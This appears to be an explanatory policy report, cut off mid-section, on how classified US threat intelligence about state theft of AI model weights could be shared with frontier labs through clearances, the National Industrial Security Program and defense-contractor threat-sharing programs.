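# How classified threat intelligence could reach frontier AI developers

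## What state threats to model weights look like and why the details are secret

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold files that foreign governments would like to copy. American intelligence agencies collect threat intelligence, which is information about who is trying to copy these files, what they want and how they work. Much of it is classified, so only people the government has approved may read it, and most of the people who guard a lab's systems have no such approval. The United States has long passed secret warnings to some private companies, including arms makers, banks and power companies. In 2025 and 2026 officials and researchers opened or proposed similar channels for labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Whether those channels are worth having depends on how much safer they would make the labs and on what the labs would give up,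 which could include some freedom to hire foreign researchers and work openly.

### Model weights and the routes to them

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A language model produces text by putting its input through a very long series of multiplications and additions in which the weights are fixed quantities. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program for combining them has the model. Copying a frontier model takes very little computing power, even though training it takes an enormous amount. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about two weeks someone had posted them for anyone to download.

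A state that gets hold of the weights avoids the cost of training the model. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt stolen American models to its own ends. It could, for instance, train away the refusals the lab had taught the model. It could also run the model where the lab cannot monitor it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) recounts how the company's threat intelligence team disrupted malicious uses of its model Claude, from hacking to weapons development, between December 2025 and August 2026. That work depends on requests passing through systems that Anthropic can monitor. Anthropic could not see what a stolen copy was doing in a foreign ministry's data center, or switch it off.

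A state might want more than the weights, though. Running them takes advanced chips, and a copy of this year's model does not show how to build next year's. A state trying to do that would want the research itself, including training methods, failed experiments and plans. A state that wants only some of a model's abilities can try distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs, without access to the weights.

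There are roughly four ways in. Hackers can break into the lab's network from outside. A state can recruit an employee, with money or threats or an appeal to loyalty, or get its own agent hired. It can work through a supplier whose software or staff the lab already trusts. Or somebody can reach the machines, or the offices, in person. Real operations mix these, since an employee's password makes a network intrusion much easier. CSET points to a further difficulty, which is that a commercial model cannot sit in a vault. Its weights have to be on servers that answer requests from huge numbers of strangers, and CSET thinks that even developing the option to protect some weights against state-level hackers could take years. (RAND, a research institute, grades lab security by the strength of the attacker it could stop, and the best-resourced states are at the top of that scale.)

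### The public record

The most detailed public case at a frontier lab involves a hidden audio recorder. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder around September 30, 2026, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. Cameras had shown Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Federal authorities arrested him on October 9 and charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. That charge doesn't require prosecutors to show that a foreign government was involved.

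Prosecutors later alleged a Saudi connection, saying that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. They also say Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). In late October, investigators were considering an economic espionage charge but had not filed one, and no completed transfer to Saudi officials had been reported, according to EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026). *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that Alfozan was released in November and that his lawyer wants to defend the case.

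OpenAI found a recorder. The claims that Alfozan planted it and that he did so for Saudi Arabia are separate allegations. Senior officials went well beyond the charge on the day they announced it. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, tied the arrest to the need to win a global "super intelligence race" and to protect American intellectual property from foreign threats. His statement is not evidence about this case, though he may turn out to be right about it.

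Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarizes for The Next Web a Financial Times investigation of state spying on technology companies, and discusses the OpenAI bug alongside two other cases. One is the prosecution of Igor D'iu, a Russian charged in November 2026 with acting as Moscow's agent against employees of a company understood to be Palantir, which makes defense software. According to the allegations described in Martin (2026), *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, D'iu's handlers sent him "target packages" on particular employees, with their home addresses, relatives, career histories and supposed weaknesses. He allegedly photographed laptop screens in cafés near the office, and carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that the handlers could operate remotely to collect data from employees nearby. He is also alleged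 to have followed one woman's car for almost 30 miles until she called the police, and to have received three cash payments of $15,000 for his work.

Palantir is not a frontier lab, and D'iu told investigators that his handlers were interested in it because it was helping Ukraine. Martin adds that it is unclear from the court filings whether D'iu got any employee data. If the allegations are true, they show how much effort a state will put into targeting a company's ordinary staff away from its guarded offices.

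Headlines in Fortune's *Espionage* section also mention a "suspected Chinese spy" in connection with Nvidia, the chipmaker. A suspicion reported in the press is much weaker evidence than an indictment, and this case has no known bearing on model weights.

Two prosecutions over secrets from Google are closer to the subject. The Department of Justice charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets and economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. Ding had promised in an application to a talent program that his company's product would help China match the international level in computing infrastructure. A jury convicted him in January 2026. His is the firmest case in the record, but the secrets were about the chips and software of Google's AI data centers rather than model weights. In the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers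 Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, prosecutors accuse three other engineers of taking secrets from Google and other firms and moving confidential data to places including Iran.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a company makes before selling shares to the public, on October 26. In an amended version, which Constantin quotes, the company wrote that it had been, and expected to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". It added that state-backed actors and competitors might put pressure on staff after they join. Companies are legally liable for false statements in such filings, so the claim about past applicants deserves some credence. The pressure on staff is only a risk that Anthropic foresees, and companies list every risk they can think of. A false identity also doesn't prove that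 an applicant is after model weights. North Korea has for years placed remote IT workers in Western companies under borrowed names, largely to earn their salaries.

In July 2026, former officials testified to the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Their testimony is worth considering because they have presumably seen classified evidence, but outsiders cannot check that evidence. The chief executive of Strider told the Financial Times that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries, but Strider sells intelligence on such threats.

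None of the court papers, company statements or press accounts in these cases reports that a foreign state has obtained the weights of a frontier model. OpenAI tightened its security in 2025 and said that no specific breach had prompted it, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. This is somewhat reassuring, but a skilled thief would copy the weights and may leave no trace the lab notices. Five people familiar with OpenAI told reporters that staff had been raising concerns about its security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). A lab that did notice a theft might keep quiet for commercial reasons. An American agency that learned of one by intercepting the thieves' communications would have a strong reason not to disclose it, because doing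 so could expose its source.

According to public accounts, neither of the two best-described cases began with a tip from an intelligence agency. OpenAI's own people found the recorder, and a frightened employee's emergency call led the police to D'iu. This is weak evidence that there were no such tips, because prosecutors try to keep them out of court papers.

### Kinds of threat intelligence

The labs have tried to get some of what they lack by hiring people from intelligence and law enforcement. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired a former CIA employee and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, and that its board includes the former NSA director Paul Nakasone. Constantin also lists people from the intelligence agencies in "internal risk" jobs at Anthropic, which involve monitoring the company's own staff. Both companies also restrict movement or access inside the firm. Former officials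 know how spies work in general, but having held a senior post does not entitle them to read current intelligence reports. What those reports could add depends on the kind of information in them.

| Kind | Example | What a lab could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical indicators | An internet address or file fingerprint from an earlier attack | Block it and search old logs for it |
| Methods | How a hacking group gets from one stolen password to the servers it wants | Close that path and set alarms along it |
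| Intentions and targets | A foreign service wants one lab's next model before release | Move staff and money to protecting that model |
| Named insiders | An engineer is meeting a foreign intelligence officer | Cut the engineer's access, or call the FBI and wait |
| Compromised suppliers | Foreign agents control a vendor's software updates | Stop the updates and look for damage |

Technical indicators are the easiest to use, because a machine can check millions of connections against a list, but they also go out of date fastest. The security analyst David Bianco explained why in 2013 with his "Pyramid of Pain". An attacker can easily change a file's fingerprint or a network address, but has to retrain people to change the way they work. Knowledge of an attacker's methods therefore lasts longer, though somebody at the lab has to turn it into defenses.

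Information about intentions is useful because it helps a security chief decide where to spend a limited budget. The name of a suspected employee is the most precise information of this kind, but also the hardest to act on. The lab may ruin the career of an innocent person who can never see the evidence or, if the name is right, alert the service that recruited the employee. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report researchers' advice to tighten controls on what employees can access, which a lab can do without anyone's name.

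Labs also have their own intelligence. Anthropic shares some of what its team learns from misuse of Claude with the authorities and other companies, and CSET cites Microsoft's work with OpenAI to monitor attacks. CSET wants governments and labs to share intelligence with each other. Sharing by labs is easier to arrange because they may usually publish or hand over their findings, subject to privacy law and contracts.

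### Who may read a secret

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, defines three American classification levels by the harm a leak could do. An official may classify information as Confidential if its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, as Secret if the damage would be serious, and as Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The level is therefore a poor guide to how useful the information is to a defender. Even a single internet address can be Top Secret if it could only have been learned by tapping a foreign agency's communications.

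Some intelligence carries restrictions beyond its classification level. Agencies keep their most closely held material in compartments, each with its own list of approved readers, who may read it only in a SCIF, a room or building accredited for the purpose.

Under the same order, a clearance, which is a favorable finding of eligibility, is only one of three requirements for access to classified information. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that they require that specific information to perform or assist in an authorized function of government. A lab's security chief who guards the company's property is not obviously assisting the government, so some agency has to decide that protecting weights counts as doing so.

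Federal law also makes the director of national intelligence responsible for protecting "sources and methods", the people and techniques that supply the information. Suppose an agency warns a lab about a plan that only six people in a foreign capital know. If the warning leaks, the foreign intelligence service has six suspects, and one of them may go to prison or die. Exposing a technical source is less likely to get someone killed, but it can end the agency's access just as completely. If the service replaces its tapped phones, the agency hears nothing more about any of its plans, including those against other targets. CSET accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to share for this reason, but suggests that agencies could still pass on what they have learned from running secure facilities.

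The agency that collected the information can also control where it goes. If it marks a report ORCON, for "originator controlled", any other agency that receives the report must get permission before passing it on. An FBI agent who learns from a marked CIA report that a lab is in danger cannot warn the lab without first asking the CIA, which weighs the danger to the lab against the danger to its source. Another marking, NOFORN, bars release to foreign nationals, so a company with many foreign engineers could not show them the report.

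Agencies do have a quick way to share part of a secret, called a tear line. The report's writer can add a second version below a line on the page, giving the substance but leaving out anything that would reveal the source. When reports were on paper, an official could tear the sheet at that line and hand over the lower half. "Tear line" now also means the text below the line, which may be unclassified or just less secret than the rest.

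### One report in three versions

An invented example makes the trade-off easier to see. Lab A is about to finish a new model. Around 600 employees of outside firms can enter its data centers, and 90 of them do maintenance at its site in Nevada. An American agency writes this:

> TOP SECRET. A source who attends planning meetings of Country X's intelligence service reported on March 3 that the service wants the weights of Lab A's next model before its release in June. The service has recruited a technician, named below, at the firm that maintains the cooling equipment in Lab A's Nevada data center. Intercepted calls confirm the recruitment. The service plans to receive the files at three internet addresses, listed below, which it has not used before.

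Suppose that Lab A's security chief has the right clearance, and the agency agrees to show the chief the report in a SCIF. The report narrows the list of suspects from 600 people to one. The chief could ask to have the technician barred, or work with the FBI to watch the technician and learn more. But the site manager who would cancel the technician's badge probably has no clearance, so the chief cannot explain the request. The chief also may not enter the three addresses into the company's ordinary firewall, because it is an unclassified machine. And if the badge stops working a week after the meeting, Country X's service will review who attended. The agency may well have shown the chief the report on condition that nobody acts on it without the agency's consent.

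The second version leaves out the source, the calls, the name and the addresses:

> SECRET. Country X's intelligence service is seeking the weights of Lab A's next model, probably before June. It intends to use a maintenance contractor with access to Lab A's Nevada data center.

Now there are 90 suspects. The chief can have all 90 checked again and escorted until the release, while telling colleagues only that security is tighter before a launch. This inconveniences at least 89 innocent people, but the source is safer because a rule for everybody on the site does not point to one recruit or one meeting. The chief still needs the agency to agree that these steps will not reveal the secret, and still needs a clearance to read the two sentences.

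Below the tear line the agency prints this:

> UNCLASSIFIED. Foreign intelligence services may use maintenance contractors to reach model weights in US data centers. AI developers should review which contractors can enter server rooms, escort them while they are inside, and check any equipment they connect.

The chief can send this warning to anyone, including the site manager, the foreign engineers who run the servers, the cooling firm and rival labs. But it contains no country, site or date, and nothing to suggest that Lab A is in more danger than its competitors. It doesn't rule out any of the 600 people on the list. Any consultant could have written it, and the chief very likely knew already that contractors are a risk. With no other evidence, the chief now has to ask the finance department for escorts at every site.

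Replacing "maintenance" with "cooling" in the tear line might have cut the lab's list from 600 to 50. But Country X's officers can also read an unclassified notice, and because they know their recruit's trade, the more specific word could have tipped them off that the recruit had been discovered.

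## The National Industrial Security Program

The security chief of the invented Lab A needed a clearance to read even the two-sentence Secret report. American companies usually get clearances through the National Industrial Security Program, which includes about 13,000 contractors. President George H. W. Bush created the program in January 1993. The National Archives' amended text of *Executive Order 12829* (1993) requires companies that receive classified information through a government contract, license or grant to protect it as well as the government would.

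The program exists to stop government secrets from leaking out of companies. Michael Thomas, who chairs the committee of officials and contractors that advises on the program, opened its March 2026 meeting with the story of Emerson Radio. The firm had a contract to make the proximity fuse, which lets a shell or missile explode near its target without hitting it. By Thomas's account in the National Archives' *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026), Julius Rosenberg stole the technology for the Soviet Union, and a Soviet missile with such a fuse brought down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960. A frontier lab has nearly the reverse problem, because it most wants to protect its own files and the government holds the secrets that might help.

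The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, runs the program for most agencies. Its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets and inspects the companies. But the director of national intelligence keeps authority over the compartmented intelligence that people read in SCIFs. Reports based on spies or intercepted calls often fall into that category, so a lab that meets all of DCSA's requirements could still need the director's consent to read them.

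### Sponsors and managers

A lab cannot apply for its own facility clearance and must be sponsored by a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor, according to *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a federal regulation in the eCFR. The lab must need classified information to meet a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign one. It must also have a record of lawful conduct, exist under American law and be located in the United States. Because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, Google could get a clearance for an American part of the company, but not for the British one.

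Sponsorship can begin while a company is still bidding for a contract, but many requests fail. The trade article *Getting a Facility Clearance* lists five top reasons for rejection, taken from a government briefing, and two of them amount to having no real need for classified access. A lab that asked for clearance to find out who was trying to steal from it would probably be rejected on those grounds, because the access has to meet a government need.

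Next the government vets the people in charge. Three posts matter most:

- the senior management official, who has ultimate authority over the facility's operations;
- the facility security officer, who runs security from day to day;
- the insider threat official, who runs the program for spotting employees who might do harm.

One person can hold more than one of these posts, but each holder must have a personnel clearance at the same level as the company's clearance. The holders of the last two posts must be US citizens.

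The government also looks at everyone else who can influence how the company is run, including directors and majority owners. It may require them to get clearances too, or it may let the company exclude them if the board formally certifies that they will see no classified information and cannot adversely affect the classified work. A company can therefore still join the program if one of its directors cannot get a clearance. Exclusion works less well for a founder who decides everything, because the board would have to certify that the founder's position gives no power to harm the contract.

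### Foreign owners

The company also fills in Standard Form 328, a questionnaire about foreign ownership, control or influence, including foreign shareholders, non-citizen directors, foreign debts and foreign income. DCSA issued a much broader version in 2025, and contractors dislike it. At the March meeting, Jane Dinkel, an industry member of the advisory committee, objected to a question about whether a company has any contracts, agreements or understandings with any foreign person or company. She doubted that DCSA had much interest in an unclassified consulting agreement with somebody in Costa Rica. Read literally, the question would also cover OpenAI's agreement with every ChatGPT subscriber in France. Jeffrey Spinnanger, who is responsible for the program's policy at the Pentagon, replied that his office had many of the same questions.

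A company with foreign investors can still qualify for the program. If the foreign stake is large enough to matter, the government negotiates a remedy, which is stricter the more power the investor has over the company.

| What the foreign investor has | Remedy | What changes at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, but no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The directors certify that the investor will have no access to classified information, and confirm this every year |
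| A right to a board seat, without control | Security control agreement | At least one independent American director with a clearance joins the board, and a committee of cleared directors oversees security |
| Control | Special security agreement | Independent American directors outnumber the investor's own, and the most sensitive information needs a further government finding |
| Control | Proxy agreement | The investor hands its votes to cleared Americans and keeps a say only on such things as a sale or merger |

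The third remedy, a special security agreement, would be a bad one for a lab that wants threat intelligence. Top Secret material and compartmented intelligence are both "proscribed information", which a company under such an agreement can get only if the government finds that access serves the national interest. For compartmented intelligence, the agency that controls it must also agree, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the program. A proxy agreement avoids this problem, but it requires investors to give up their votes, which few would accept after paying billions of dollars for shares.

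The government has not published a finding on any of the labs, so one can only guess from what is known about their shareholders. OpenAI's largest foreign investor is SoftBank of Japan, which put its stake at about 11 percent at the end of 2025 and then agreed to invest more. MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi, also owns shares. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has the right to appoint the company's directors, and neither investor is known to have a board seat, so a board resolution would probably be enough. If SoftBank won the right to name a director, OpenAI would need the measure in the next row of the table.

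Anthropic has taken money from MGX and from the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. Their holdings appear to be small and none is known to have a board seat, so the answer is probably the same. The funds of Qatar and Abu Dhabi also invested in xAI, but SpaceX, a long-standing military contractor controlled by Elon Musk, took over xAI in February 2026. Google's parent has foreign shareholders, but its two founders, both US citizens, hold just over half the votes.

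Besides owning shares in OpenAI, SoftBank and MGX help pay for Stargate, the venture that builds data centers for OpenAI, and SoftBank's chief executive became Stargate's chairman. An official deciding whether a foreign company could reach OpenAI's secrets might reasonably worry more about who finances the data centers than about an 11 percent stake. A lab that is always raising money would also have to keep updating its answers about foreign ties. A cleared company has to report material changes in those ties, in practice within 30 days, but Dinkel told the committee that completing the new form properly can take months. The company must also tell the government about any ongoing negotiations that could reasonably lead to foreign control.

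Some companies avoid much of this by creating a subsidiary that does only government work, according to *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's primer published on Cooley GO. Google has Google Public Sector, and the Pentagon's June 2025 award notice for OpenAI named OpenAI Public Sector LLC. DCSA considers a parent and its subsidiary separately, and the parent can sometimes go without a clearance if it is formally excluded from anything classified. This arrangement makes sense for selling to the military, but it could be useless for protecting weights, because the people who guard them would most likely work for the excluded parent.

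### Storage and SCIFs

A facility clearance makes a company eligible to see classified information, but the company can't store any until DCSA separately approves its safes, rooms and alarms. Computers that process classified information need their own authorization. Compartmented intelligence needs a SCIF, which must meet the director of national intelligence's standards for features such as walls, locks and alarms. Some SCIFs also need shielding against TEMPEST risks, the danger that someone outside could reconstruct what a machine is doing from the signals it gives off.

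Contractors are not convinced that all of this money is well spent. Christopher Stolkey, another industry member of the committee, said that security leaders with an extra million dollars would likely spend it on insider threats, cybersecurity and their supply chains before TEMPEST. Insiders, cyberattacks and supply chains are also the main ways into a frontier lab, and a SCIF used to store printed warnings does not protect the lab's model weights.

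A lab that only wants to read warnings may not need its own SCIF. The rules allow for companies whose staff see classified information only at government sites or other contractors' facilities, so the lab's security chief could read the report at an FBI office. This is much cheaper than having a SCIF but slower in an emergency, and the chief would have to remember the details without bringing back classified notes.

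Congress has also ordered a pilot program of shared classified sites, where small or unusual contractors can use another organization's cleared rooms and computers. DCSA said at the March meeting that it was carrying out a plan to give companies access to Secret-level systems at such sites. Those systems could hold the shorter of Lab A's two classified reports, but not the one based on a human source and intercepted calls.

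### Duties that come with a clearance

eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) contains the government's detailed rules. A cleared company must train its cleared employees when they start, give them refresher courses, and debrief them when their access ends. It must also inspect itself at least once a year, and the senior management official must certify the result in writing. DCSA also inspects the company, sometimes without warning, and may look into any area or container under the company's control.

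A company must also report to DCSA any suspicious contacts with its cleared employees and any adverse information, other than rumors, that casts doubt on their trustworthiness. It must report lost secrets, new managers and changes of ownership to DCSA as well. It must report actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its locations to the nearest FBI field office, promptly and in writing. If OpenAI's San Francisco office had been under these rules when its staff found the recorder behind the television, this duty would plainly have applied. The same passage does not oblige the government to tell the company about spies it suspects.

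The insider threat program is relevant to labs because recruiting an employee is one of the best ways to steal weights. The company has to collect information from across the business that might point to such a person, and pass it on. But the manual defines an insider as a cleared employee with authorized access, so at a lab where 40 people have clearances and 2,000 engineers do not, the required program could cover only the 40 and leave out nearly everyone with access to the weights. A sensible lab would extend the program to everyone with that access, but it could do so today without a clearance.

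It is unclear how well the government enforces these rules. DCSA conducts less than 40 percent of the inspections it is supposed to, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA completed more than 4,600 security reviews and recorded over 800 violations. A possible future inspection offers little reassurance to an agency deciding whether to trust a lab with the name of a recruited technician.

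### Time and cost

DCSA will not estimate how long a facility clearance takes because there are too many variables. The published deadlines apply to the company, which has 20 days from DCSA's welcome email to submit its ownership documents and forms, and 45 days to submit its managers' fingerprints and requests for investigation. At the March meeting, DCSA reported between 350 and 360 open cases and said that processing times were falling, but did not give the current figure.

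Clearance times are better documented for people than for companies. Investigating and deciding on a Top Secret clearance took 205 days across the government in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to official reports cited in Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*. The official figure for a Secret clearance in that quarter was 104 days, but the next report changed it to 92 without explanation. These times overlap with the company's own processing because the government clears the company and its key managers together. DCSA can also grant an interim clearance, with limits on what it covers.

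Compartmented intelligence takes much longer. Stolkey said that accrediting a facility alone takes 12 to 18 months. Spinnanger estimated that a company can't perform work at that level until 48 months after the government has defined what it needs, a delay he called unacceptable. His figure was rough, and he had a reason to stress the delay because he was arguing for shared sites, but officials don't usually exaggerate how slow their own department is. Part of the wait comes after a person has a clearance, when an agency still has to admit them to the compartment. One part of the Air Force has cut the time for that step by 60 to 80 percent.

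Even half of 48 months would be far too slow for a lab. Lab A's report came in March and concerned a model due for release in June. A lab that began the process on the day of the report would get its SCIF after the model had been released, copied by competitors and probably retired.

Official sources give little information on what a company pays. According to GAO, DCSA spent over $160 million on industrial security in fiscal 2025 and had more than 470 staff, but that figure covers the government's spending on all contractors. The government pays for background investigations. The company pays for its security staff, rooms and computers, and for the time its executives spend filling in forms. These costs are small for a lab that spends billions of dollars on computing. The attention of the few senior people who are cleared and also understand the company's systems is scarcer than money.

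### The labs' existing contracts

At least some of the labs have already done part of this work to sell to the military. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, that the publication got by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence analysis and combat.

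The evidence of classified work is strongest for OpenAI. An amended contract dated February 27, 2026, covers the use of its models on classified military networks. It also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in each region. These engineers would almost certainly need clearances. Google and xAI also reached follow-up agreements for classified networks, but the government has not yet released the equivalent documents.

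In May 2026, DW reported, the Pentagon announced such agreements with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. According to the Miami Herald, a Pentagon official said that some had active contracts while others had only agreements, with formal contracts to follow.

Anthropic is the exception. It refused to sign a follow-up deal that did not forbid using its models for domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated it a "supply chain risk", which led to a legal battle. Before the dispute, Anthropic's models had reached classified networks through Palantir.

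The Palantir arrangement shows why it is hard to infer a lab's clearance from a contract. A cleared contractor or the military's own staff can run a model on a classified network without anyone at the lab seeing classified information. The documents described by The Intercept don't show which labs have facility clearances, or at what level. The companies can't easily disclose this either, because the rules forbid contractors to use their clearances in advertising. They are allowed to advertise jobs that require a clearance, so recruitment pages are among the better public clues.

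### Access follows the contract

Even if a lab meets all of these requirements and has a sponsor, cleared managers, a board resolution about SoftBank and a secure room, it still has no right to read a report about a plot to steal its weights.

The operating manual's need-to-know rule limits contractors to the classified information they need for tasks "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or program". Suppose Lab A has a contract to help the Air Force plan its aircraft repairs. Its engineers may see the classified repair data because they need it to do the job. They don't need a report that Country X has recruited a technician in Nevada, so the contract gives the government no reason to share it, even though that report might matter more to Lab A than anything else the government could show it.

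The program's manual tells a cleared company's senior management official to make decisions "based on classified threat reporting", so cleared companies are evidently expected to receive such reports. But the passage ties those decisions to the harm that would follow from losing classified information, and the weights on a lab's commercial servers are ordinary company property. If a foreign government planned to attack the copy of a lab's model on the Air Force's network, the lab would have a decent claim to be told. Its claim would be much weaker for the same weights on its commercial servers, which a competent spy would target instead because they are easier to reach.

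The second objection comes from the contracts. All four of the July 2025 agreements allow the Pentagon to give the labs "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats" to inform the development or release of technologies. The more natural reading is that the Pentagon wants to explain the threats its forces face so that the labs build useful tools. But a friendly official might say that the clause also covers a plan to steal a model before its release, since such a threat ought to inform the release. That reading may be the nearest thing to an opening in the contracts now public. In either case, the clause permits briefings but doesn't require them. It also covers only what the Pentagon may release, and the best report may belong to the CIA.

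The government could fix this without changing the program. Under the manual, a "classified contract" can be a license, a grant or an agreement as well as a purchase, and need-to-know can be based on a program as well as a contract. So an agency could sign an agreement with a lab whose stated task was to protect frontier model weights from foreign states, which would make warnings about those states essential to the work. The rules also allow a limited clearance, tied to one narrowly defined agreement or circumstance, if the sponsoring agency explains the compelling need and formally accepts the risk. This seems to suit a lab better than a full clearance, though the lab would still have to meet the ordinary conditions on managers and foreign owners. Agencies can also clear individuals outside the program, as they do in some other industries.

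Until somebody writes such an agreement, a lab's access depends on its relations with its government customers. Anthropic has no follow-up deal with the Pentagon, although any foreign intelligence service would want its weights. If a company no longer needs classified information for a contract, DCSA may terminate its clearance, and the company must then return or dispose of the classified material it holds. Another agency could sponsor Anthropic instead, but the administration had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's tools, which discourages sponsorship. Country X would presumably try to steal from a lab regardless of the lab's relations with the Defense Secretary.

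Microsoft and Amazon have long held classified contracts, and both run data centers where labs keep their models. Either company might learn of a threat to a lab's weights through its contracts and strengthen its own defenses without being free to tell the lab why. This could help, but the lab would still not know to watch its own employees.

### Directors and advisers who already have clearances

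An AI developer may already have people with clearances on its staff or board, but they could not simply attend a classified briefing and pass the warning on to the company. At OpenAI, for example, former NSA director Paul Nakasone sits on the board. In June 2025 the Army made Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, a lieutenant colonel in its reserve, and Army officers normally need at least a Secret clearance.

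An AI company's employees who learn of a threat through other cleared work, such as reserve duty, are not allowed to warn the company, even if their clearance is at the right level and the danger is real. A cleared person may see classified information only for a task that requires it. An officer who reads a report on reserve duty has a need-to-know for that duty, which does not extend to work at the company. Most of the people at the company who could act on the warning have no clearance, so telling them would be an unauthorized disclosure and possibly a crime. The duty of secrecy continues after the job that gave access ends.

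A director cannot share a classified report with a colleague just because the colleague has a clearance. There must also be a classified contract or program that requires the information, and the company must have its own facility clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), neither a contractor nor its employees may have access until the government has approved the company. If the report is marked ORCON (originator controlled), sharing it also requires the originating agency's consent, which a director cannot give, however senior their previous position.

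A lab can't get around this by having an adviser cleared. An employer may sponsor only its own staff, and only when access is essential to a classified contract, according to *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?*, an article for employers. If the lab gets a facility clearance, the rules on managers apply to its directors, and the government may let the board exclude some of them from access to classified information. A director could then hold a Top Secret clearance from a government advisory panel but be formally barred from all classified information at the lab.

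A director might act on the knowledge without revealing it. For example, a director who has read that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal the next model could vote for a bigger security budget and argue for it using only press reports. This would be hard to prove, and it may well happen. But federal ethics rules forbid people who serve the government part-time, as many advisers do, from using nonpublic information to further a private interest, and protecting a company's most valuable asset looks a lot like one. The approach also works badly, because the director can't share the details. The director can say that contractors deserve more attention, for example, but not that the problem is the firm that maintains the cooling equipment in Nevada.

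Directors can also lose their clearances for reasons unrelated to the company. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the revocation of clearances held by a group of former senior intelligence officials. At the advisory committee's March 2026 meeting, Charles Sowell, an industry member, said contractors had still received no formal guidance on what to do when former officials on their boards lose their clearances.

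## Threat sharing with defense contractors

A facility clearance requires a company to protect the government's secrets but doesn't entitle it to warnings about spies. The Pentagon shares warnings through a separate program, which companies have been able to join without a clearance since 2024. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend American networks, also offers military suppliers its own free services. AI labs with Pentagon contracts may be able to use both, though the government set them up mainly to protect its own information.

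### The Pentagon's voluntary program

The cybersecurity program for the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the US military, began in 2008 with 16 members, according to ExecutiveGov. Its rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015). To join, a company must own or operate a "covered contractor information system". This is an unclassified computer system that holds sensitive information from the company's work for the Pentagon, such as engineering drawings of a missile part.

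The company then signs a standard contract called the Framework Agreement. It can't read the agreement until it has applied and the Pentagon has confirmed that it is eligible (Department of Defense, 2024). Either side can leave at any time. Members don't have to act on the warnings they get, and those that do act at their own risk and expense.

The Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3) does the daily work of combining members' reports with government intelligence and public research, and sending out technical indicators and reports on hackers' methods. It also passes on "downgraded classified information", which is similar to what an agency prints below a tear line. Members can receive classified reports electronically if they have a facility clearance at the Secret level or above, approved storage, an account for handling encryption equipment, and access to the Pentagon's secure phone and data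 systems.

The duty to report hacks comes from a company's contracts, so it applies whether or not the company joins the program. A contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting a covered system must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours. It must hand over any malicious software it isolates and keep copies of the affected machines' contents for at least 90 days. It must also provide access to any further information or equipment the Pentagon requests for a forensic analysis. The program encourages but does not require members to report other suspicious activity.

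Members also get technical help. *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, 2026 slides by Kalka, the director of the center's sharing program, describes free malware analysis, exercises in responding to a break-in, and sensors that look for odd patterns in encrypted traffic. Another service analyzes members' firewall logs and automatically blocks the connections it scores as most dangerous. Volunteer researchers also probe contractors' public websites for flaws, and a company can get this help without joining, according to DC3's *DIB Support and Resources*.

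### Why the Pentagon dropped the clearance requirement

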